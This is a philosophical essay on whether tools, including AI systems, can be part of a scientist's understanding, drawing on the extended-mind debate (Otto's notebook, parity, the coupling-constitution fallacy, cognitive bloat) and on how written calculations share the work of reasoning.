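# Extended mind, external representations and scientific understanding: can an AI tool be part of what a scientist understands?

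## What it means to understand something in science, and the parts a tool can play

To understand something in science is to grasp how it works, not just to know facts about it. Philosophers of science and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) ask what this grasp consists in, how people acquire it, and who or what can have it. Scientists seldom reason entirely in their heads. They draw diagrams, work through equations on paper, run simulations and, lately, put questions to AI systems. Most people would say these tools only help a scientist understand. The view that they are sometimes part of the understanding itself draws much of its support from the extended-mind thesis, proposed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998, which holds that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind.

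Philosophers of science long avoided the topic of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of explanation in the 1960s, distrusted understanding because he associated it with a feeling, which a bad explanation can produce as easily as a good one. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since people have to believe what they know, yet few conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Serious interest in the topic returned after 2004, when Henk de Regt separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other.

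### Three people and the tides

Suppose that Maya, Joel and Ines live by the sea. Maya knows that the moon causes the tides. A reliable teacher told her so, and she knows nothing more about it.

Joel can recite the standard explanation of the tides, the one NASA gives to the public. The moon's gravity raises two bulges in the ocean, one facing the moon and one on the far side of the Earth. As the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both bulges in a day, so they get two high tides, a little over twelve hours apart.

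Ines can say what would change if the moon were farther away. The force that raises tides falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the moon's distance would cut its effect to an eighth, or 0.125, of what it is now. She can then compare this with the sun's effect. According to NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, the sun is 27 million times as massive as the moon but 390 times as far away. The cube of 390 is about 59 million, and 27 divided by 59 is 0.46, so the sun's effect on the tides is now a little under half the moon's. With the moon twice as far away, the sun's effect would be nearly four times the moon's. By this simple estimate, the largest tides would shrink to about two fifths of their present height, and high water would stay close to the same hours each day instead of drifting later with the moon.

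Joel could also memorise the cube law and the answer about the doubled distance, but he couldn't use the law to work out an answer nobody has given him. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, makes this point using the tides and a broken car. A mechanic tells Grimm that the gauges aren't working because the ignition switch is bad. Grimm has every reason to agree, but still does not see how a bad switch could have that effect. More testimony may not help, because a person can accept each further step without seeing how it depends on the one before.

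Understanding a phenomenon scientifically means being able to see or work out how its parts depend on one another, not only knowing facts about it. A what-if inference is a conclusion about what would happen, or would have happened, if some factor were different. Ines makes such inferences correctly over a fair range.

Maya seems to understand something about the tides. A reviewer objected to Grimm that someone who knows the cause also knows that the effect would not have happened without it, and so has a shallow understanding rather than none. Grimm was sympathetic, and understanding plausibly comes in degrees. But knowing only the cause gives Maya little to reason with, and the one what-if inference she can draw is wrong. She will say that there would be no tides without the moon, but the sun would still raise them at a bit less than half the strength.

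### Grasping, and the feeling of having grasped

Philosophers' usual word for what Ines has and Joel lacks is "grasping": the act or state of seeing how facts and principles connect. The word is a metaphor, and Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, treats it frankly as a placeholder for whatever relation joins a mind to an explanation so as to produce understanding. (His own proposal is that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it.)

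Grimm has done the most to explain what the metaphor of grasping means. His *Understanding*, a handbook chapter drafted in 2009, starts with physical grasping. A person can grasp a baseball by holding it, but can grasp a simple system of levers by moving one and watching what the others do. On his account, mental grasping is like working the levers. Toon's *Where is the understanding?* draws two marks of grasping a principle from Grimm's work: the ability to apply it to the world, and the ability to anticipate how a change in one of its variables alters the others. Ines shows both, since she sees that the cube law applies to the sun as well as the moon, and she can say what follows if the distance increases or decreases.

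Not everyone thinks grasping is anything special. In their introduction to *Scientific Understanding and Representation*, Khalifa, Lawler and Shech describe a "received view" that understanding something is simply knowing a correct explanation of it. Khalifa, who has defended a version of this view at length, accepts that understanding involves abilities, but thinks they are ordinary ones that scientists already use when they test an explanation against its rivals. On that view, Ines just knows more than Joel, and knows it better. De Regt objects that understanding requires skills that knowledge does not. The gap between Joel and Ines is real on either account, but the two sides disagree about whether it is a gap in knowledge or in something else. This matters for tools because knowledge passes easily from one party to another and skill mostly does not.

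Joel, meanwhile, may feel that he understands the tides perfectly well. This feeling, the sense of understanding, can be present when the ability is missing. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows the psychologist Frank Keil in treating it as a signal that a person has learned enough to get by and can stop looking. The signal is unreliable. Keil and his colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew how various devices work. The participants then had to explain the workings in detail, answer a diagnostic question and read an expert's explanation, and after each step they rated their original knowledge again. The ratings dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked at their own ignorance. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so the overconfidence seems to be particular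 to explanations.

Keil suggests that one cause is that people mistake what they can read off an object in front of them for knowledge in their heads. The participants were ordinary people, so Ylikoski's claim that scientists have the same illusion is a hypothesis, but he has decent reasons for it. For example, journals have guidelines for presenting data and methods but almost none for presenting explanations.

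### A state or an ability

Understanding, as distinct from the feeling of understanding, can be seen as a cognitive state or as an ability. On the first view, a person who understands a phenomenon has something in mind, perhaps a mental model, that captures how its parts fit together. On the second, understanding the tides consists in being able to do what Ines does. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski take the second view in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, where they identify understanding with the ability to make correct what-if inferences.

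Looking for the right internal state and looking for ability can seem to give different verdicts about what understands. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes two imaginary computer programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, and ignores air resistance. On a certain test LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%. Someone who looks for the right internal state will still prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance and the table does not. Someone who looks for ability would have to prefer LOOK-UP only if the test measured the whole ability. LOOK-UP has no answer for times that are not in its table, so a sensible ability view also prefers EQUATION and treats the test score as poor evidence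 of understanding.

Some accounts treat understanding as both a state and an ability. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), says that to understand a thing is to have a representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. He adds that the manipulations must be mental. If that requirement is right, understanding is inside the head by definition.

A separate dispute is whether understanding must be true to the facts, as "factivists" hold. Their opponents, including Catherine Elgin, point out that science relies on useful falsehoods such as frictionless planes and gases whose molecules do not attract one another. Joel's two bulges are another example. OpenStax's *Ocean Tides and the Moon*, a textbook chapter, calls the simple model oversimplified and notes that it would give tides only a few feet high, far lower than those in Canada's Bay of Fundy. Strevens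 defends the truth requirement by arguing that a good idealization leaves out only what makes no difference to the thing explained. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski instead apply the requirement to the inferences a person draws, which seems the more workable standard here. The bulge model supports correct answers about the moon's distance and wrong ones about the height of the water at Fundy, so a person who uses it understands the tides in the first respect but not the second.

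### Representations and their vehicles

Ines may use the back of an envelope to work out the effect of a more distant moon. Her notes are an external representation, which is something outside the head that stands for a subject matter and that people use to reason about it. Diagrams, equations and computer models are all external representations.

Any representation has a content and a vehicle. The content is what it represents, for instance that the tidal force falls with the cube of distance. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content, such as ink, chalk, the charges in a memory chip or a pattern of activity in Ines's brain. The same content can have many vehicles. Some philosophers use "vehicle of understanding" loosely, for any representation through which a person comes to understand something. John Greco, for example, calls a street map the vehicle and the streets the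 object. The question about tools needs a stricter sense, in which a vehicle of understanding is a physical thing whose states or operations are part of what makes it true that someone understands. Everyone agrees that brains contain such vehicles, but there is disagreement about whether external objects such as envelopes ever do.

Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, makes this debate possible. If Ines believes that high water comes at noon, a functionalist would say her belief is whatever state arises in her from reading the tide table and, together with her wish to keep her boat off the rocks, sends her to the harbour at eleven. That state happens to involve neurons, but the description doesn't require them. Anything else that played the same role in her life would have the same claim to be her belief. A page or a program could therefore qualify, but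 only if it actually played that role, and philosophers disagree about how finely to describe the role.

### Four parts a tool can play

Saying that a tool "helps" a scientist understand can cover several different claims. They can be separated by whether the tool is treated as a source, an aid, a vehicle or a subject. This is a working arrangement rather than an established classification.

A source is something from which a person takes facts or explanations, such as Maya's teacher or a printed tide table. Philosophers disagree about whether a source can pass on understanding as well as facts. Myles Burnyeat thought it could not pass on understanding in the way it passes on knowledge. Grimm has since offered a counterexample in which someone arrives late, says "traffic", and the person waiting understands at once. The example works because the listener already knows how traffic delays people.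 Someone who lacks the relevant background, as Maya does, still has to do most of the work of understanding after consulting the source.

An aid helps a person come to understand something, and the person can then understand it without the aid. If Joel plays with an animation of the Earth and moon until he can answer new questions about them with the screen off, the animation was an aid.

Suppose Ines cannot keep track of the cubes and ratios in her head. She answers what-if questions about the tides quickly and correctly with pencil and paper, but can answer hardly any without them. Calling the paper a vehicle means that it is part of her understanding, as her neurons are. Toon argues that grasping can take place partly in such materials. Her difficulty without the paper shows that she depends on it, but does not settle whether it is part of her understanding. She also depends on her heartbeat,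 and nobody counts her heart as part of what she understands about the sea. Defenders of embedded cognition, the rival view, hold that thinking depends heavily on outside things but happens entirely inside the organism.

A subject is whatever does the understanding. Usually it is a person, but people also speak of groups as understanding things. Toon gives the example of saying that scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, now understand why fundamental particles have mass. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying what counts as the AI system before asking whether it understands. The system might be a trained model alone, the model with internet access, or a human and a model taken as one unit.

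Being a vehicle of understanding is different from being a subject that understands. Ines's neurons are vehicles of her understanding but understand nothing themselves, so a tool could be part of her understanding without understanding anything either. A machine could also understand the tides completely and leave her no better off than Maya.

Four kinds of tool raise these questions most sharply in current science:

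- A simulation is a program that calculates how a system behaves, usually step by step, from equations or rules that people wrote down.
- A trained predictive network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure has tuned on data until the outputs fit, without anyone writing the rule that connects input to output.
- A language-model assistant produces text, including explanations and computer code, in reply to what a person types.
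- An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching, running code and checking results, without a person directing each one.

None of these tools always plays the same part. The assistant is a source when it tells Maya what causes the tides, and an aid when it sets Joel questions about nearer and farther moons until he can manage them alone. Whether it could be a vehicle depends on whether anything outside the body can be one. Clark and Chalmers argue that something can.

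## The argument that minds extend into tools, and the objections to it

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player rotates them to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with three ways to tell whether a shape will fit. A player can imagine rotating it. A player can press a button to rotate it on the screen, and then look. A future player might have a brain implant that rotates an image of the shape as fast as the computer does, and might choose each time between the implant and ordinary imagination.

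People do use the button in this way. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose 1994 study Clark and Chalmers draw on, calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn a shape to help decide whether it fits, not only to get it into position. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make thinking easier. Filling a hole in a dam with cement is a merely pragmatic action, because the builder only wants a sound dam.

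Clark and Chalmers think that the three cases are alike. Turning a shape in imagination is plainly thinking, and the implant seems to do the same job. The button does that job too, and the obvious difference between the two devices is that the implant sits inside the skull. From this they draw a rule, the parity principle. If a part of the world works as a process that we would not hesitate to call cognitive "were it done in the head", then that part of the world belongs to the cognitive process.

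The principle does not require the outside process to resemble anything human brains now do. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence, Clark adds the example of a Martian born with machinery for rotating images at high speed. We would readily call the Martian's rotations mental, although no human brain contains such machinery.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the most persistent critics of the thesis, deny in *The bounds of cognition* (2001) that the Tetris cases are alike. They point out that a player using imagination works with a mental representation of the shape, while the shape on the screen represents nothing and is simply the shape that has to fit. They add that Clark and Chalmers say too little about the implant. If it works on representations, as imagination does, it is unlike the button, and if it works like the game's circuitry, it is unlike imagination. This somewhat weakens Clark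 and Chalmers's argument, since the cases look so similar partly because the implant is only sketched. But to show that pressing the button is not thinking, Adams and Aizawa must argue separately that thinking has to involve a certain sort of representation.

Even if the Tetris argument works, it establishes only extended cognition, the view that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the body. Clark and Chalmers accept that someone could agree with this and still hold that beliefs, desires and experiences are all in the brain. The extended mind thesis is the stronger claim that mental states, such as standing beliefs, can be partly made up of things outside the body. A standing belief is one that a person has without currently thinking about it, as most people believe that Paris is in France even while they sleep. Clark and Chalmers leave conscious experience out of the claim and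 allow that it may be entirely internal. They explain in a footnote that their names are listed in order of degree of belief in the central thesis, so they may not have been equally sure of it.

### Otto's notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he finds the address in his notebook and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she remembered it.

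The natural objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and reports that it is still the reply he hears most often. He answers that we could equally say that Inga believed her memory held the address, consulted it, and only then formed a belief about the street. Nobody says this, because it adds a step to every explanation of what she does without improving any of them. Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory, so the extra step seems just as unnecessary for him.

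Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he will walk to 51st Street. On their view, he and Otto have different beliefs even though their brains are the same. Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and others had already argued that the content of a thought can depend on the thinker's surroundings, for instance on what the local water is made of. Clark and Chalmers make a different claim, about the vehicle of a belief, meaning the physical thing that carries it. On their view, the ink in the notebook is part of the vehicle of Otto's belief and affects which street he walks to.

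The argument depends on how Otto uses his notebook. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it. He can easily get at the information, and he automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, which is why the entry exists. Philosophers often call these conditions of trust and availability "glue and trust".

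Clark and Chalmers question the requirement of past acceptance, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs subliminally or through memory tampering, without ever consciously accepting them. A footnote suggests that one could drop the requirement, and Clark's later list leaves it out.

The conditions are meant to keep the mind from spreading too far. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail them unless the user was unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. Clark later said that a book in his home library fails, and so does searching Google on a phone, because people do not automatically believe what they find. (Language models raise the same question about trust.) But in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind* (2008), Chalmers was ready to treat his iPhone as part of his mind. Other people can also qualify, at least in principle. Clark and Chalmers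 mention a very interdependent couple, and a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes to eat.

### The argument in three premises

The case of Otto can be put as a short argument:

1. What makes something a standing belief is the role it plays in guiding a person's reasoning and action.
2. The address in the notebook plays that role for Otto.
3. Whether something is inside or outside the body makes no difference, in itself, to whether it is a belief.

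It follows that Otto's belief about the museum is partly in his notebook.

Few critics dispute the premise that being in the brain cannot be what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa call it "true and obvious". They compare thinking with digestion. Some spiders inject their prey with enzymes and suck out the result, so part of their digestion happens outside their bodies. Thinking could have turned out the same way, but Adams and Aizawa hold that human thinking, as a matter of fact, did not. The two sides therefore disagree about the roles that processes play.

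Clark and Chalmers argue that the most obvious differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory don't stop the notebook from playing the role of a belief. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also interfere with Inga's brain. Otto cannot read his notes in the shower, but Inga cannot consult her memory while she is asleep either. Otto has to look at a page, whereas Inga just remembers. But in the film The Terminator, the title character sees the information he recalls displayed in front of him, and viewers don't conclude that he has no memories.

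Keith Butler, another critic, objected that Otto's brain, not his notebook, makes the final decisions about what he does. Clark replies that the same test would exclude much of the brain from the mind. If only the frontal lobes make final decisions, then Inga's stored knowledge doesn't make them any more than Otto's notebook does, yet we still count that knowledge as part of her mind.

Kim Sterelny raised a more interesting difference between notebooks and memory. A notebook is in a public space, where other people can deceive us. Animals have evolved to be wary of what comes in through their senses, but they have no such need to guard against their own memories. Clark accepts this and argues that if Otto came to suspect that someone was altering his notes, and started to double-check them, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. This is consistent, but it oddly implies that Otto's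 mind would include more of the world if he checked his sources less carefully.

### How finely to describe a belief

A more serious challenge comes from the psychology of memory. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, describes experiments in which people learn pairs of names, such as those of husbands and wives. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. They learn these significantly more slowly because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. A notebook wouldn't produce this effect, because someone who wrote both lists in it would copy the second as easily as the first and could read off the right answers straight away.

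Rupert makes the same point with the generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower found in 1969 that people remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence linking them than if they read one, such as "The cow chased the ball." A notebook should preserve the pair equally well whoever made up the sentence. Rupert did not try either experiment with notebooks, but his predictions are hard to doubt. He concludes that memories and written records are different kinds of thing, and that we would learn little about either from a science that lumped them together.

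Clark does not dispute the data. He and Chalmers claimed only that the information in Otto's notebook guides him as a belief would, not that the notebook works like a brain in detail. Clark even adds another difference, that an experimenter can change someone's memory of the colour of a car in an accident but cannot change a written note in the same way. In both cases, the person uses whatever they retrieve, from memory or from the note, to answer questions and form further beliefs.

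Clark and Chalmers favour a coarse description of the role a belief plays. Information can fill that role if the person normally trusts it and it guides their choices, reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways. Clark thinks any finer description would exclude too much. The details probably differ between people, and from hour to hour in the same person. It would also be strange to deny that an alien has beliefs because its memory is slightly faster or more reliable than ours.

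Rupert anticipated this argument. He grants that we can define a "generic memory" that covers both brains and notebooks, but he doubts that it would explain anything. A man who lives in a library, for example, has access to everything in its books. To explain why he gets some questions right, we need to know that he looks up the answers in the stacks and how he does so, not just that he has access to the information.

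Each side seems right about its own examples. A psychologist needs Rupert's distinction to predict Otto's mistakes, but a friend can explain why Otto is walking towards 53rd Street without it. Clark and Chalmers, however, say that their wider notion of belief is more useful in explanation, and one walk to a museum is weak evidence for that. Clark offers the study of how people interact with computers as the beginning of a science of extended minds, but he does not cite any law from that field that covers both brains and notebooks. He also argues, fairly, that the processes inside the head may be as varied as those outside it. If so, the right conclusion might be that "memory" is not a very useful scientific category.

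Rupert prefers embedded cognition, the view that thinking stays inside the organism however much outside help it needs. Suppose someone wants to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. A quick look for signs of life is enough to find the friend, without comparing everything in sight with a detailed mental picture. The surroundings make the problem easier, but the person solves it. On this view, Otto's notebook helps him think without being part of his mind.

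Rupert argues that we should choose the embedded view if it explains as much as the extended one, because it requires less change to what we already believe. He also warns against inferring that something is part of a process because the process depends on it. A historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but it doesn't follow that the economy was part of the invasion.

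Clark and Chalmers would reply that the embedded view is more complicated, because it adds a step in which Otto reads his notebook and forms a new belief. Rupert answers that this step is needed to explain some of what Otto does. If Otto keeps a list of couples in his notebook and Sarah keeps hers in her head, they will perform differently in a quiz because Otto has to look things up. So simplicity does not settle the question in Clark and Chalmers's favor when we want to explain anything more detailed than which street Otto walks down.

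### Being connected to thinking and being part of it

Clark and Chalmers describe a person and a tool as a coupled system. Each affects the other, and taking away the tool lowers the person's performance, as taking away part of the brain would. Adams and Aizawa answer that a thing can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they illustrate the objection with a joke about a pencil that thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was "coupled to the mathematician." In a thermostat, a metal strip controls the heater by expanding as the room warms. The strip and the room constantly affect each other, but the expansion happens only in the strip. Similarly, the kidneys could not filter blood if the heart did not pump it, yet the heart does no filtering.

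Philosophers now call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Aizawa (2012), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, complains that defenders of extended cognition still underestimate how often it appears in their own literature. Clark and Chalmers may not commit it, however, and even Adams and Aizawa admit that the 1998 argument is more sophisticated than this. Clark replies that neither a notebook nor a neuron thinks on its own, and that what matters is the part each plays in a larger system. The right kind of connection to Otto enables the notebook to play such a part, which doesn't imply that any connection would do.

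This answers the joke about the pencil, but it relies on some idea of what makes a part cognitive. Adams and Aizawa call this the mark of the cognitive, and complain that Clark and Chalmers do not provide it. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, turns the complaint into a dilemma. Without an independent mark, we cannot tell which processes would count as cognitive if they were in the head, so we cannot apply the parity principle. If we have such a mark, we can apply it directly to the notebook and do not need the principle. Rupert, in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012), likewise concludes that the principle cannot pick out cognition by itself, and thinks we should first work out which systems are cognitive.

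Clark answers that we already have a rough grasp of how cognitive processes guide intelligent behaviour, and that we use it whenever we decide that an animal is thinking. That seems true. On this view, the parity principle is useful for guarding against prejudice about where cognition can happen, but it gives little help in deciding hard cases.

Adams and Aizawa offer a partial criterion for thinking, which is that it must involve non-derived content. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to use them, so their content is derived. Inga's memory of the address doesn't depend on any such agreement. By this criterion, the notebook entry is not a belief, however faithfully Otto follows it.

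Clark doubts that the distinction between derived and non-derived content is clear, but he accepts it for the sake of argument. He denies that every part of a thought process must have non-derived content. People sometimes solve a problem about sets by picturing overlapping circles. Convention determines what the overlap means, but the picturing is surely part of their thinking. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words, which they later inspect and interpret. We would readily call these images part of their memory.

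Adams and Aizawa had conceded that perhaps not every element of every cognitive state needs content of its own. Clark is too quick to say that this leaves him no case to answer, because they were thinking of items like punctuation marks and brackets, and a whole notebook is a much bigger exception. Still, the overlapping circles are a good counterexample to the strict requirement. A looser requirement would be that derived content has to be linked to non-derived content somewhere in the system. Otto meets this requirement whenever he reads and understands his notes.

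The Martian example proves less than the example of the circles. In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply that they never disputed that extended cognition is possible. Many functionalists and some opponents of functionalism accept that it is. Adams and Aizawa dispute whether ordinary people with pencils and notebooks are actual cases of it. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both of their main objections.

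### If the notebook counts, what else does?

If we describe the role of belief coarsely enough for Otto's notebook to qualify, we may have to count much else as belief too. Critics call this problem "cognitive bloat". In Rupert's example, Otto can easily telephone directory assistance, does so whenever he needs a number, and believes whatever the operator tells him. Unless we require that he accepted the information in the past, this absurdly implies that Otto already has a true belief about the telephone number of every listed person in the country.

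Restoring the requirement of past conscious acceptance rules out the telephone directory, since Otto has never consciously accepted most of its numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside the head, which gives the inside a special role after all. It then seems more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that it is part of him. Clark and Chalmers could accept this, as Rupert acknowledges, because their thesis requires only that some of Otto's belief be outside his head. But they cannot comfortably use past acceptance to exclude the directory while doubting that belief requires such acceptance.

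The philosopher Mark Sprevak takes the worry further by imagining an alien that stores its memories "as a series of ink-marks" (quoted in the blog post *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition*, 2013). Functionalists generally want to allow that creatures very unlike us could have minds. But if they count the alien's marks as memories, they must also count the marks in a human diary that works in the same way.

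The argument so far supports Clark and Chalmers. But suppose an alien hatches with an encyclopedia written in ink inside its head and has not yet looked at most of it. Someone who is generous about alien minds will probably say that the alien already has the information in mind. By parity, a person who owns an encyclopedia and has never opened it should have the information in mind too. The trust-and-availability conditions would exclude the unopened encyclopedia, but it is hard to see why things outside the head must meet them if things inside need not. Rupert observes that ordinary memories often fail such conditions, since we cannot always recall them when we want to and we distrust some of those we do recall.

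Sprevak finds this conclusion so implausible that he counts it against functionalism itself. He argues that any functionalist account of belief strict enough to exclude the encyclopedia would also exclude Otto's notebook.

One way out is to distinguish, as *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* does, what it takes to be a psychological state of some kind from what it takes to be a belief in particular. Human belief might require certain relations to consciousness or to deliberate judgment. The aliens could have their own family of interrelated states, and human diaries might belong to neither family. This rescues functionalism, but the notebook's entries probably would not count as beliefs. Wadham reaches a similar result in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*. He rejects Sprevak's argument, but he also denies that the common-sense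 functionalism Clark relies on implies an extended mind.

Clark and Chalmers had suggested that the further a case is from Otto's, the less clearly it counts as belief, and that sometimes there is no definite answer. This is a sensible view of borderline cases, which many useful concepts have, but it does not explain why trust and easy access should be the features that count.

### A smaller mind

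Brie Gertler accepts more of Clark and Chalmers's argument than most critics do. In *The Narrow Mind*, she sets it out in seven steps and grants, for the sake of argument, that the notebook does for Otto what a standing belief would do. She rejects the familiar assumption, shared by the three premises above, that standing beliefs are part of the mind. If stored memories and notebook entries are on a par, we can exclude both from the mind. On her view, only occurrent states, the thoughts and experiences a person is having now, are mental in the full sense, and other states are mental only because they can give rise to these.

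Gertler argues that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only through what he thinks when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting and took "51st" for "53rd", he would go to 53rd Street like Otto. She also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin brother, Ingo, and that each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it holds Ingo's too, and each brother has the same access to the other's beliefs as he has to his own. This conflicts with the common view that people know their own minds in a way that nobody else can.

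Clark answers a similar worry by imagining that scientists found a way to tap into someone's stored memories. The memories would still belong to that person, so perhaps their privacy is just an accident of how brains work. Gertler can accept this, because she thinks that privileged access applies most clearly to occurrent states and that stored memories were never private in the relevant sense.

Clark and Chalmers had considered a view like Gertler's and dismissed it as extreme, saying it would reduce a person to a bundle of passing thoughts with nothing to hold them together over time. Gertler replies that a person's thoughts can belong together because one lasting organism produces them, just as cars made by one factory belong together because they share an origin, although the factory is not itself a car. This is a decent answer to what unites a life, but it is still awkward to say that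 Inga, while asleep, believes only in a derivative sense that the museum is on 53rd Street.

The published version, *Overextending the mind?* (Gertler 2007), keeps the same conclusion. Some readers will find it harder to accept than the extended mind, but it makes clear that the Otto argument shows, at most, that the notebook and the stored memory should either both count as part of the mind or both be excluded. Clark and Chalmers need a further reason to count both.

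### Tools that do what brains do badly

Much of this argument concerns how closely a notebook resembles a memory, which a later group of philosophers thinks is the wrong question. Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, describes many cognitive states and processes as hybrids, spread unevenly over brains and other things. He takes the word "exogram", for an external symbol, from the psychologist Merlin Donald, who contrasted it with the "engram", or memory trace in the brain. Exograms last longer than engrams, hold more and move more easily between media, and people can retrieve and rearrange them in more ways. Richard Menary, who edited the collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), defends a related view called cognitive integration.

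One view holds that outside resources count as part of the mind because they complement the brain. Philosophers often call this the second wave of extended-mind theory, and the appeal to parity the first. Sutton, Harris and colleagues (2010) argue in *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering* that quite different resources can combine into one system and change what remembering or deciding is like.

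Adams and Aizawa's own example illustrates the idea well. To multiply 347 by 957 in the head, a person has to remember each carried digit while working out the next product, and keep track of which column each digit belongs in. On paper, the person can see the carried digits and the columns. Most people will reach 332,079 much more reliably this way because they can use vision for work that memory does badly, and making the paper more like a brain would not help.

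Rupert's evidence that negative transfer affects memory but not notebooks counts against the claim that Otto's notebook is just like Inga's memory. But a defender of complementarity would expect such differences, because people would have much less reason to keep a notebook if it suffered from negative transfer too.

A defender of embedded cognition would also expect tools to complement the brain by working differently from it. Adams and Aizawa use multiplication with pen and paper as an example of a tool with no cognitive properties helping someone get round the limits of memory. They can agree with Sutton about everything the pen and paper do and still say that only the person is thinking. Complementarity gives a better account of why people use tools, and it means the extended view doesn't have to treat every notebook as a memory. But it leaves open whether the person and the tool form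 one thinking system or the person is a thinker with good equipment. Integration is a promising test, since some tools are much more deeply involved in a task than others, but Adams and Aizawa can still ask why even very deep involvement should make a tool part of the thinking.

### What carries over to understanding

To find out whether a tool can be part of understanding, we do not first have to settle what Otto believes. Given the agreement about location, the fact that Ines's pencil and paper are on the desk does not by itself show that they lie outside her understanding of the tides.

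But Otto is a poor model for understanding. Terry Dartnall put a case to Clark in which someone has a chip in the head that gives access to a treatise on nuclear physics. Having the chip does not make this person know about nuclear physics, and the treatise might even be in a language the person cannot read. Clark replies that people can learn a Latin text by heart without understanding it, and that we still count this as some kind of knowledge. That may be enough to defend extended memory, but it does not help with understanding, because the person reciting Latin understands no more than Joel does when he recites his memorised account of the tides. If having a text in the head need not amount to understanding, having it in a notebook certainly need not. The Tetris player is a closer comparison, since the player turns the shape on the screen to work something out.

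The trust condition is also hard to apply to understanding. Automatic acceptance makes Otto's notebook look more like a belief. But Maya accepts what her teacher tells her about the moon just as automatically, and doing so adds little to her understanding. A person who understands something can often tell when an answer looks wrong, and an outside resource that discouraged such checks might leave its user with more beliefs but less understanding.

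In one respect understanding is an easier case than memory. If understanding the tides means being able to make correct what-if inferences about them, it matters less whether the process shows negative transfer or the generation effect. Ines can be right about a more distant moon by doing the arithmetic in her head or by writing out the cubes and ratios. Rupert's remarks about development matter more here. Children learn skills with particular objects and then apply them to quite different ones, which he takes as a reason to credit the skills to the child rather than to the child and the objects together. Ines could say something similar about her envelope, since she can throw it away and use another.

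Gertler's narrow conception of the mind, on the other hand, fits understanding badly. We say that Ines understands the tides even when she is asleep or thinking about lunch. If only her present thoughts are mental, either her understanding comes and goes with them or it is not a mental state in the full sense. An account of understanding as an ability can accept the second option more easily than an account of belief can, but it then has to explain which physical things the ability depends on and which of them are parts of it. That requires looking closely at what diagrams, equations and models do when someone reasons with them.

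## How diagrams, notations and models share the work of reasoning

A long multiplication shows in detail how a person and a page can divide the work. To find 567 × 843 by the school method, the person multiplies 567 by each digit of 843, starting from the right, and adds up the results:

```
       567
     × 843
   -------
     1,701    (567 × 3)
    22,680    (567 × 40)
   453,600    (567 × 800)
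   -------
   477,981
```

The person does all of the arithmetic, but in very small pieces. The first row needs only 3 × 7, 3 × 6 and 3 × 5, with the carried digits added on. The whole calculation takes nine such products and a few additions, and the person never has to think about a number larger than 56. Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, describe how a similar calculation is divided between the person and the page. The person remembers the meanings of the numerals, the times tables and the procedure, while the page holds the shapes and positions of the digits and the layout of the rows.

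The page stores 1,701 while the person works out the other rows. It also lines up the hundreds digits 7, 6 and 6 in one column, so the person can see that they belong together. Part of the rule is built into the layout too. To multiply by 40, the person multiplies by 4 and starts the row one place further left, which multiplies the result by ten. A child can do this correctly without knowing why it works.

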